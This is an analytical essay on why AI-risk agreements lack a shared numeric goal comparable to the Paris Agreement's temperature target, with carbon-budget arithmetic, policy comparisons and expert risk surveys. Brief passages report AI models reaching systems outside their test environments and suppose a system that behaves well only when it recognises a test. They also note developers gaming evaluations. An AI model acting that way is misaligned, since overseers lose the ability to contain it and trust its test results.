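# The lack of a shared numeric goal for AI risk like the climate temperature target

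## What a collective goal does in an agreement built on voluntary pledges

Pledge-and-review is a type of international agreement in which each party sets its own commitment and the parties then review all the commitments at fixed intervals. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which 196 parties adopted in December 2015. Together, the parties aim to keep global warming since pre-industrial times well below 2°C and to try to stop it at 1.5°C. This temperature target is a collective goal, an outcome that all the parties adopt together and that anyone can use to judge their combined effort.

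Governments and companies have since begun to make agreements about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some contain pledges and some provide for reviews, but none has a numeric goal that serves the same purpose as the climate temperature goal.

### The Paris pledge cycle

Under the previous climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiators bargained over an emissions target for each industrialised country and wrote the results into the treaty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each party instead writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Most pledges promise a cut in greenhouse gas emissions by a given year. A party must prepare and submit its pledge and take domestic measures to try to achieve it, but missing the figure does not by itself break the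 treaty.

Article 4 also contains what diplomats call the ratchet, an expectation that each new pledge will go further than the party's last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition".

Every five years, under Article 14, the parties carry out a global stocktake, an assessment of their combined progress towards the agreement's long-term goals. It does not grade individual countries, whose reports go through a separate review. In the first stocktake, which ended in 2023, the parties were found to be off track, and new pledges fell due in 2025. The next stocktake is due in 2028 and the next pledges in 2030. At least on paper, governments therefore have the collective result available when they write their next pledge.

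Very little in this cycle compels anyone. The treaty requires its compliance committee to be non-adversarial and non-punitive, and most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for their new pledges without penalty. If anything in the agreement moves governments, it is information about the shortfall and the resulting pressure, both of which depend on the shared goal.

### Four jobs of the shared goal

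The most basic function of a collective goal is to provide a standard for judging whether the pledges add up to enough. Suppose the world had only three countries, and their pledges would leave them emitting 10, 8 and 6 units a year, or 24 in total. Without a goal, an assessor could report that the countries had made pledges and were keeping them, but not whether 24 was low enough.

With a numeric goal, people can also calculate how far the pledges fall short. If scientists estimate that emissions of 18 units in the target year would fit the temperature goal, the gap in the example is 24 − 18 = 6. In general, if *p* is what each party would still emit after keeping its pledge and *B* is the total that fits the goal, the gap is the sum of all the *p*s minus *B*. This subtraction isn't possible when the goal is stated only in words. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed its parties to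 preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but if one government said the world's efforts fell short of that and another denied it, they couldn't settle the dispute by arithmetic. Governments with a numeric goal can still disagree about the estimate of *B*, but they are at least discussing the same quantity.

Parties also need a collective goal to judge when to do more. The ratchet in Article 4 compares a party only with its own past. A country that promised a 1 per cent cut last time and promises 2 per cent now has gone further, and it could continue at that pace for decades and still meet the expectation of progress. The parties can judge whether such steps are large enough only by comparing where the pledges lead with where they agreed to end up. If the gap has not closed since the last stocktake, they have reason to pledge more, and once it closes they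 have reason to hold steady.

The goal also gives critics outside the negotiations a standard that governments themselves accepted. A campaigner who thinks a pledge is weak can judge it against that standard without having to defend a personal view of how much warming is tolerable. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, rates national pledges by whether they fit the 1.5°C limit. Courts use the figure too. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal and held that each country's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to achieving it.

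The goal does not assign responsibility for closing the gap. In the example, each of the three countries can argue that the other two should remove the 6 excess units. The Paris negotiators deliberately left that question open because earlier attempts to divide the burden by treaty had gone badly. So even a good number leaves a pledge-and-review agreement with a central weakness, because it makes a collective failure visible without making any one party responsible for it.

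### AI agreements in December 2026

An AI model is a program that a developer produces by training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the program does well on example data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

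Catastrophe here means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, draws the line differently. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists three catastrophic risks: human extinction caused by an AI whose aims its makers did not intend, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious actors. The first is a harm, the second is a condition that could lead to harm, and the third is a kind of conduct. Negotiators who wanted a number for catastrophe would first have to agree on which of these counts.

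Ana Palacio's *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) explicitly takes the climate treaty as its model. Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, wrote the commentary for Project Syndicate. She describes the Paris framework in one sentence, as one of "voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation", a description that omits the temperature goal. She would add a lesson from nuclear non-proliferation, that states that do not trust each other also need testing, limits and verification.

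Her agreement would contain:

- common definitions for frontier models, and thresholds above which a model gets closer scrutiny;
- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- shared standards for evaluating models, with independent testing of systems that pose risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making;
- protection of model weights against theft or leakage;
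- rules for using AI in sensitive sectors.

Technical bodies would review and strengthen each element over time. Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments, which makes the proposal stricter than the Paris Agreement on enforcement.

Every item on the list is an action for the parties to take. An assessor could count the countries that have an incident-reporting law, or the share of frontier models that independent testers have examined, and could report that both figures had risen. In the climate example, an assessor can use the 18 units to judge whether progress is sufficient, but the proposal has no equivalent. Palacio does ask for mechanisms to assess the "credibility and impact" of commitments, but she doesn't specify impact on what. Her opening image comes close. She pictures AI as a steep curve and society's capacity to absorb it as a shallow slope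 beneath, and the distance between the two is an outcome of a sort. But neither line has a unit, and the slope includes regulation, school curricula, business models and people's ability to tell truth from simulation. She was writing a newspaper-length essay, not a treaty draft, and may have left the matter to negotiators.

The White House accord is an actual agreement, though between a president and companies. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas most researchers use it for AI far more capable than people. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026),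 which quotes the document at length, gives a different title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to in the text, which is about a page long. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

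None of the four layers contains a numeric goal, according to press reports. The closest is a clause in the first layer, under which companies are to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This implies a target of zero. The clause came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. But the four layers include no common rule for counting such cases, and the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so outsiders would have trouble using the implied zero as a standard.

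Another difficulty is that the auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A firm therefore passes with modest controls that work but not with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Paris Agreement also lets each party define its own commitment, so that freedom is not by itself the defect. But the Paris parties then compare the total with a temperature goal that none of them can redefine alone. If all six companies passed their audits, the results would not show whether their combined risk was acceptable.

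Some collective review may follow. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirement, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

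Britain's proposal comes closest to naming an outcome. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the compact's core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and lists four guardrails. People should be able to get AI to do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

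None of this includes a number. But human control is an outcome, whereas Palacio's elements and the accord's four layers are procedures. The compact would therefore give its parties a goal they could fall short of, much as the 1992 climate convention did, but no way to calculate the shortfall. It might soon become more detailed, because the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China to take part.

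The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both governments' announcements, in which they say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Two months later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The September arrangements contain no pledges that could be added up, and the principle agreed in Shenzhen has no measure attached to it.

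### Four candidate numbers

Four kinds of number could in principle serve as a shared goal for AI risk. Only a limit on the probability of catastrophe describes an outcome, as the temperature goal does. The other three are quantities that people hope will track the danger.

- A limit on the probability of catastrophe would commit the parties to keeping the chance of such an event, over a stated period, below an agreed figure.
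- A cap on training compute would forbid anyone to train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, a threshold that a technical body could revise under the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).
- A limit on measured capability would stop developers from passing an agreed level of tested ability until stated safeguards exist, an idea related to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, in which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked that developers make a high-confidence case for safety before deploying models above set thresholds.
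- A fixed share for safety research would oblige developers or governments to devote at least a given percentage of their AI spending, or of their computing power, to making the technology safe.

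## How the climate temperature goal was chosen and how the stocktake calculates with it

The temperature goal was once one of several candidates for a climate target. Another was a cap on the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, which international policy focused on until the early 2000s, according to the climate physicist Piers Forster in Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*. An economist mentioned a temperature limit in passing in 1975, and countries adopted one in the Paris Agreement in 2015. Scientists gave reasons for the limit in the intervening years, but none of those reasons showed that 2°C or 1.5°C was the one correct figure.

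### From an aside to a European target

The economist William Nordhaus argued in papers of 1975 and 1977 that, as a first approximation, people should keep the climate within its natural long-term range. He wrote that warming of 2 or 3°C above the temperature of the day would take the climate outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. He gave no data for this and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the target back to this passage and reports that by 2010 Nordhaus had forgotten writing it. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) likewise traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s onwards to guide climate decisions.

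In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases also proposed 2°C, but for a different reason than Nordhaus, who had described it as the limit of past experience. The group argued that above 2°C the risks of grave damage to ecosystems and of abrupt responses would increase rapidly.

In 1995 the German government's Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) calculated a limit for global warming. It took the highest global average temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years, 16.1°C, and added half a degree of tolerance to get 16.6°C. The average at the time was 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit was 2.0°C above the pre-industrial level. The weak point is the half degree, which the council chose itself. With no tolerance the same method gives 1.5°C, and with a full degree it gives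 2.5°C.

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the physicist behind WBGU's reasoning, convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C above the pre-industrial level. They added that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions, according to DeSmog (2022). Later studies found that 550 parts per million would probably bring considerably more than 2°C of warming, and the temperature goal was kept instead of the concentration goal.

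### Was 2°C a scientific finding?

The accord that governments produced at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Jaeger and Jaeger examined the two kinds of scientific argument for this limit and concluded that neither shows why it should be 2°C rather than another number.

Evidence about different climate risks supported different limits, which weakens the argument that 2°C is the threshold of a catastrophe. One much-studied risk was a breakdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Experts put the chance of a breakdown this century anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, and simulations suggested that the currents would survive warming of up to about 2.5°C, which would justify a looser limit. But warming of 2°C might raise the seas by more than 30 metres over the next few thousand years, and on that ground 2°C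 is already too much.

The other argument weighs costs against benefits. Nordhaus later adopted this method, and by 2008 his model put the best long-term outcome at about 3.5°C. The EU's ministers claimed in 2005 that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger calculated from the ministers' figures that tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would gain about 0.5 per cent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 per cent. Those figures would have justified a stricter limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. The same method could therefore support anything from 0.5°C to 3.5°C, depending on the assumptions about damage and how much weight to give the future.

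Jaeger and Jaeger prefer a third reading, in which 2°C is a focal point. In game theory, a focal point is a solution that people converge on because it stands out, even though others would have worked. Their example is the urban speed limit of 50 km/h. No accident study could show that 50 is right and 47 is wrong, but drivers need a common limit, and a round number is easier to settle on. Evidence still matters because it rules out limits such as 10 or 100 km/h.

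According to *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French policy institute IDDRI, 2°C was the only formulation the parties could agree on, and it was both the most readable and "the vaguest and the least directly binding". A temperature goal does not specify how much any government must cut its emissions. The parties only took note of the Copenhagen accord, but they wrote the goal into the Cancún Agreements a year later. Even then, according to MIT, nobody had a clear idea of what meeting it would take. In *Beyond 'dangerous' climate change*, Anderson and Bows (2011) criticized the Copenhagen text for focusing on peak years and long-term targets and leaving out the total quantity of emissions, on which the temperature mainly depends.

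### How 1.5°C got into the treaty

The Cancún Agreements also provided for a review of the goal between 2013 and 2015, in which the parties would consider strengthening it to 1.5°C. For the review, government delegates questioned climate scientists in a series of meetings called the structured expert dialogue. The experts reported that warming of up to 2°C should not be considered safe, since serious harm was already occurring at lower levels.

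The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 44 low-lying island and coastal countries, had campaigned for 1.5°C for years. For some members, warming of 2°C instead of 1.5°C would mean losing much of their land. Rueanna Haynes, one of its negotiators, told Carbon Brief for *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible* that the alliance wanted an outcome in line with the dialogue's underlying message. By the Paris conference, more than 100 developing countries supported the lower limit, and many industrialised countries joined them during the talks, according to RenewEconomy's *How 1.5 became the most important number at the Paris climate talks*. The final text kept both numbers, with firmer wording for 2°C.

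Most of the scientific work on 1.5°C came afterwards. In Paris the parties invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, to prepare a special report on the new limit, which it published in 2018. In *A history of the 1.5°C target*, Cointe and Guillemot (2023) conclude that the number began as a political initiative inside the negotiations and that the IPCC then endorsed it. They call this process "political calibration", meaning that climate science and climate politics had come to depend on each other.

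The island states deny that the 1.5°C figure is arbitrary, and did so again in AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026). They have a point. The IPCC's special report found, for instance, that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Scientists could establish how much harm each limit would allow and who would suffer it. Governments had to decide whether that harm was acceptable, and their answer changed once the countries with most to lose had organised. This change also counts against one detail of the focal-point account, since Jaeger and Jaeger had thought 2°C a much better focal point than 1.5°C, though they allowed that another number might replace it.

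### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Governments can calculate with the goal because of a regularity in the climate system. Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of CO2 that people have ever emitted:

*warming from CO2 ≈ k × cumulative emissions*

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate, about 200 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. That makes *k* about 0.0005°C per Gt, or half a degree per 1,000 Gt.

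The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel. As CO2 accumulates in the air, each further tonne traps a little less extra heat than the one before. But the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each further tonne, so more of it stays in the air. Warming also roughly stops when net CO2 emissions reach zero. The timing of emissions therefore hardly affects the eventual temperature, and scientists can translate a temperature limit into a fixed total of CO2 emissions, the carbon budget. This relationship was clear by the IPCC's 2013 assessment, three years after the parties formally adopted 2°C.

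The part of the budget still unspent is roughly

*R* = (*T*limit − *T*now − *T*other) ÷ *k*

where *T*now is the warming that people have caused so far and *T*other is the further warming to expect from everything except CO2. That includes methane, and also the loss of cooling as countries clean up the sulphur pollution that reflects sunlight.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 1.5 − 1.37 = 0.13°C. If only CO2 caused warming, the remaining budget would be 0.13°C ÷ 0.0005°C per Gt = 260 Gt. The central estimate from the same project (IGCC) is half that, 130 Gt from the start of 2026, mainly because the budget has to leave room for non-CO2 warming (*T*other).

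A remaining budget this small is sensitive to small errors. A change of 0.05°C in any of the three temperatures shifts it by 100 Gt, more than two years of emissions. The estimate for the start of 2025 was also 130 Gt, according to *International in 2026*. The world emitted about 42 Gt during that year, so researchers must have revised the budget upwards by about the same amount.

Because nobody knows *k* exactly, each budget gives only a probability of staying below 1.5°C. The 130 Gt gives an even chance. For a two-in-three chance, the budget at the start of 2025 was 80 Gt.

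### From the budget to a pathway

A carbon budget is a total, but governments make pledges for particular years, so modellers have to spread the budget over time. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts 2026 CO2 emissions at 43.3 Gt, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use. Subtracting this from the 130 Gt budget leaves 86.7 Gt at the start of 2027. If emissions stayed at the 2026 level, the world would use that up in 86.7 ÷ 43.3 = 2.0 years, at the end of 2028.

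Suppose instead that emissions fall in a straight line to zero. A graph of them is then a triangle, whose area is half the starting rate times the number of years. Setting the area equal to the budget gives

years to zero = 2 × 86.7 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 4

so the world would have to stop adding CO2 by the end of 2030. No government plans anything of the kind, and in October 2026 UNEP concluded that warming would exceed 1.5°C, at least for a time.

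By the same arithmetic, a limit of 1.7°C instead of 1.5°C adds 0.2 ÷ 0.0005 = 400 Gt to the budget, and the straight line then reaches zero after about 22 years, in 2049. Far more elaborate models give a similar result. In UNEP's most ambitious remaining scenario, net CO2 emissions reach zero around 2050 and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, before large-scale removal of CO2 from the air brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

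Real pathways also include other greenhouse gases, which analysts convert into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect and report as CO2-equivalent. Many pathways can fit the same budget, because steeper cuts or more CO2 removal later can make up for slower cuts now, so modellers have to judge which pathways are feasible. For its latest scenario, UNEP kept the near-term growth of nuclear, wind and solar power in line with current trends and limited the use of bioenergy and CO2 storage, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the work. Different judgements on these points would have produced a different number for 2035.

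### Adding up the pledges

In the last step, analysts subtract *B* from the sum of the *p*s, as in the three-country example. They read *B* off the pathway, so it is an annual amount, unlike the carbon budget *R*.

Analysts can't add up the *p*s directly, because governments write their pledges in different forms. Some promise a cut from a past year's emissions, others a cut relative to economic output or to a forecast of what they would otherwise have emitted. Some make part of the pledge conditional on foreign finance. Analysts have to convert them all into tonnes and make an assumption for countries with no new pledge. A common format would help, but at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on guidance for the features of pledges, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

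UNEP publishes the best-known version of the result in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the summary of the latest edition, which puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 Gt of CO2-equivalent and compares these cuts from that level:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if governments carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
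| Pathway that keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Pathway with the smallest remaining overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

A 15 per cent cut would leave emissions of about 50 Gt in 2035, and the most ambitious pathway requires about 32 Gt. These rounded figures give a gap of roughly 18 Gt. UNEP estimates the gap at 16 Gt for that pathway and 6 Gt for the 2°C pathway.

These gaps are smaller than those of a year earlier, which *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (Global Issues, 2025) puts at 23 Gt and 12 Gt, but governments had not done better. Most of the apparent improvement came from a change in *B*. UNEP's older 1.5°C pathway assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. They did not, so UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025 and peaks at a higher temperature. Measured against the old pathway, the 1.5°C gap would have grown to 25 Gt. Rogelj warned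 readers not to mistake the smaller figure for progress. Comparing two years' gaps means little unless both use the same pathway.

Analysts can also calculate in the other direction, from emissions to temperature. UNEP estimates that fully delivering current pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. Policies already in force would lead to 2.8°C. If countries also met all their net-zero promises, warming would be limited to about 2.1°C. Some projections from before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision at COP31, cited the fall from 4°C to 2.6°C as evidence that the agreement is working. The fall is real, but cheap solar and wind power would have caused some of it without a treaty, and the calculation can't separate that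 part from the agreement's effect.

### The two stocktakes

Delegates to the global stocktake receive this arithmetic from the IPCC, from countries' own progress reports, and from the UN climate secretariat, which adds up the pledges. Technical experts discuss the material with the parties for about a year and a half, then governments negotiate a political text by consensus.

The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The parties recognised that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2019 levels by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. They acknowledged that they were not on course for this and called for global efforts, including tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and a transition away from fossil fuels. The percentages applied to the world as a whole, and each country could decide what they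 meant for its own pledge.

The pledges that followed fell well short of the 60 per cent cut in the stocktake. *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035* (Aris, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the UN secretariat projected 2035 emissions about 10 per cent below the 2019 level. It was the first time the UN had projected an absolute fall. The delay has also increased the yearly cuts needed. The 43 per cent target would have needed cuts averaging 5.0 per cent a year from 2019, whereas UNEP's new pathway, though less ambitious, needs 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035.

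The second stocktake opened on 18 November 2026 at COP31 and will end in 2028. Countries first disagreed about how to respond to the shortfall and what evidence to use. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) reports that developed countries pressed for a faster move away from fossil fuels, while developing countries asked for grants, technology and attention to past emissions. Countries also disagree about the timing of the IPCC's next assessment. Developed countries and the poorest countries want it ready for the stocktake, but several large developing economies oppose a rushed schedule. Nobody at the launch seems to have disputed that the world is off track. COP31 closed without its planned overall decision, after the EU insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels.

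### What the goal left open

The treaty does not specify a probability of meeting its temperature goal. A government that wants an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and one that wants a two-in-three chance need different carbon budgets, yet both can say they are following the treaty. "Well below 2°C" has no agreed value either. UNEP's 2°C pathway has a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, which some governments would not accept as "well below".

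The text also does not define how to measure the temperature. 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but most scientists do not count this as a breach because they judge the goal by averages over about two decades. By convention, they use 1850 to 1900 as the "pre-industrial" period because good records begin then. Scientists settled these matters among themselves without much trouble, which suggests that the disagreement was small compared with the one over shares.

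The largest omission is how to divide the budget among countries. The agreement refers to equity and to "common but differentiated responsibilities" but gives no formula. Two simple rules for dividing the 130 Gt give very different results. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and produces about 13 per cent of its CO2 from fossil fuels, while India has about 18 per cent of the people and produces about 8 per cent. An equal share per person would leave the United States about 5 Gt, roughly one year of its emissions, and India 23 Gt. Sharing the budget in proportion to current emissions would give the United States 17 Gt and India 10 Gt. A rule that counted past emissions would give the United States a negative share.

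People can defend each of these rules as fair, and climate science does not determine which one to use. Under the Paris rules, each government explains in its pledge why it considers its contribution fair, so each can pick the principle that suits it. In the example, the two countries' shares total 28 Gt under the first rule and 27 Gt under the second. If the United States claims its share by current emissions and India claims its share by population, their shares total 40 Gt. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, but its emissions still count against the same budget.

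## Why AI risk has no equivalent of atmospheric carbon dioxide

Governments that argue over fair shares of the carbon budget are at least dividing the same tonnes. They can do so because carbon dioxide in the air works as a state variable, a measurable quantity that sums up the condition of a system. Five properties make it usable:

- People can observe it now. Scientists have measured the concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, when it was about 315 parts per million. It now exceeds 425.
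- It adds up everyone's contribution in one unit. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas has the same effect as a tonne from Gujarat.
- It has a stable relation to harm. More of it means more warming, along the nearly straight line that gives the carbon budget.
- It changes slowly. The concentration rises by less than 1 per cent a year, so a measurement is still roughly right when governments meet to discuss it.
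- It is hard to falsify. A government can under-report its emissions, but it can't alter the air above other countries' measuring stations.

No quantity proposed for AI risk has all five. Researchers can measure many things about an AI model, some very precisely, including its training compute, test scores and pretraining loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text). But these measurements describe the model, and the danger also depends on who can use it, what they want and what could stop them.

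### The same model can be safe or dangerous

Take a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and some invented figures. In a given year there is a 50 per cent chance that a competent group tries to use the model for this, a 1 per cent chance that the group gets past the developer's safeguards, and a 2 per cent chance that the attack then succeeds. The chance of a disaster that year is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001

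or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a thief publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can strip out the safeguards. The middle figure rises to nearly 1 and the risk to about 1 in 100, but the model's training compute and test scores are exactly what they were before. Carbon dioxide has no such middle term. A molecule of it traps the same heat whoever released it and for whatever reason.

When the danger comes from the AI system itself, the risk also depends on whether the system's aims match those of its makers, how much control people have given it, and whether they can take that control back. More capability can raise or lower the risk, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers.

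The conditions that determine AI risk can change much faster than the atmosphere. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Any effect the order had on the risk came within days. A theft of model weights could have the opposite effect just as quickly, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

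AI measurements are also easier to falsify than measurements of carbon dioxide. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test, or withhold its strongest model from testing. A harder problem is that a system may only appear to be under control, which is one of the dangers people fear. If such a system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its results would look reassuring even though it was dangerous.

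### Dangers that do not add up

AI risk lacks the second property, a common unit for everyone's contribution, for a reason that economists worked out decades ago. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine into a shared good in different ways. Ordinarily, the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which applies the idea to relations between countries, calls this an aggregate-effort good. Cutting emissions is the standard example.

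In a weakest-link good, the result depends on whoever does least. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. Barrett's examples include the eradication of smallpox. Almost every country had stopped the disease by the mid-1970s, but the world was not free of it until Somalia stopped it in 1977.

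If *x* is each party's effort, the two cases are

*aggregate effort:* *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

*weakest link:* the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ

Suppose ten countries each score 9 out of 10 for how well they control dangerous AI models, for a total of 90. A few years later, nine have improved to 10 and the last has abandoned its controls and scores 0. The total is still 90, so a stocktake that added up national scores would show no change, although one country now has no protection.

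Many of the AI dangers that people call catastrophic are weakest-link dangers, in which one actor's failure can be enough to cause a disaster. A single laboratory might lose control of a system, or a single group might spread a pathogen. Six companies signed the White House accord, but even if all six kept it perfectly, a seventh could still cause a disaster. The Paris stocktake avoids grading individual countries. A similar assessment of weakest-link AI dangers would leave out most of what matters, because it would not identify the worst performer.

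Other harms do accumulate. Each fraud, for example, adds to the total losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. Only some of these losses involve AI, but an agreement could in principle cap those that do. The parties could stay well under that cap even in a year when a laboratory lost control of a model.

There is one unit in which even weakest-link dangers can be added, at least roughly. If each actor has a small and independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does so is

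1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

which is close to the plain sum of the *p*s. With nine developers at 0.01 per cent each and a tenth at 5 per cent, the result is 5.09 per cent, nearly all of it from the tenth. So probability could do for AI what tonnes do for the climate, if anyone knew the *p*s.

### What experts say the probability is

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The best-known attempt is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, respondents estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way that was just as lasting and severe. The question specified no time frame.

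The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The spread is so wide that the median describes very few of the respondents.

The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written on behalf of the group that ran the survey, gives a median of 5 per cent for three versions of the question and 10 per cent for the fourth. The fourth version asked only about disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. It got the higher median even though loss of control is just one of several ways AI could cause extinction, and so cannot be more probable than all of them together.

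Every respondent got two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and AI Impacts considers the finding robust because no version of the questions produced a median below 5 per cent. That is a fair defence of the claim that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the difference between 5 and 10 per cent would matter a great deal for a treaty.

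Some researchers reject attempts to put a probability on AI risk. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in one such survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the survey's framing. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that requests for a probability hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers with an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

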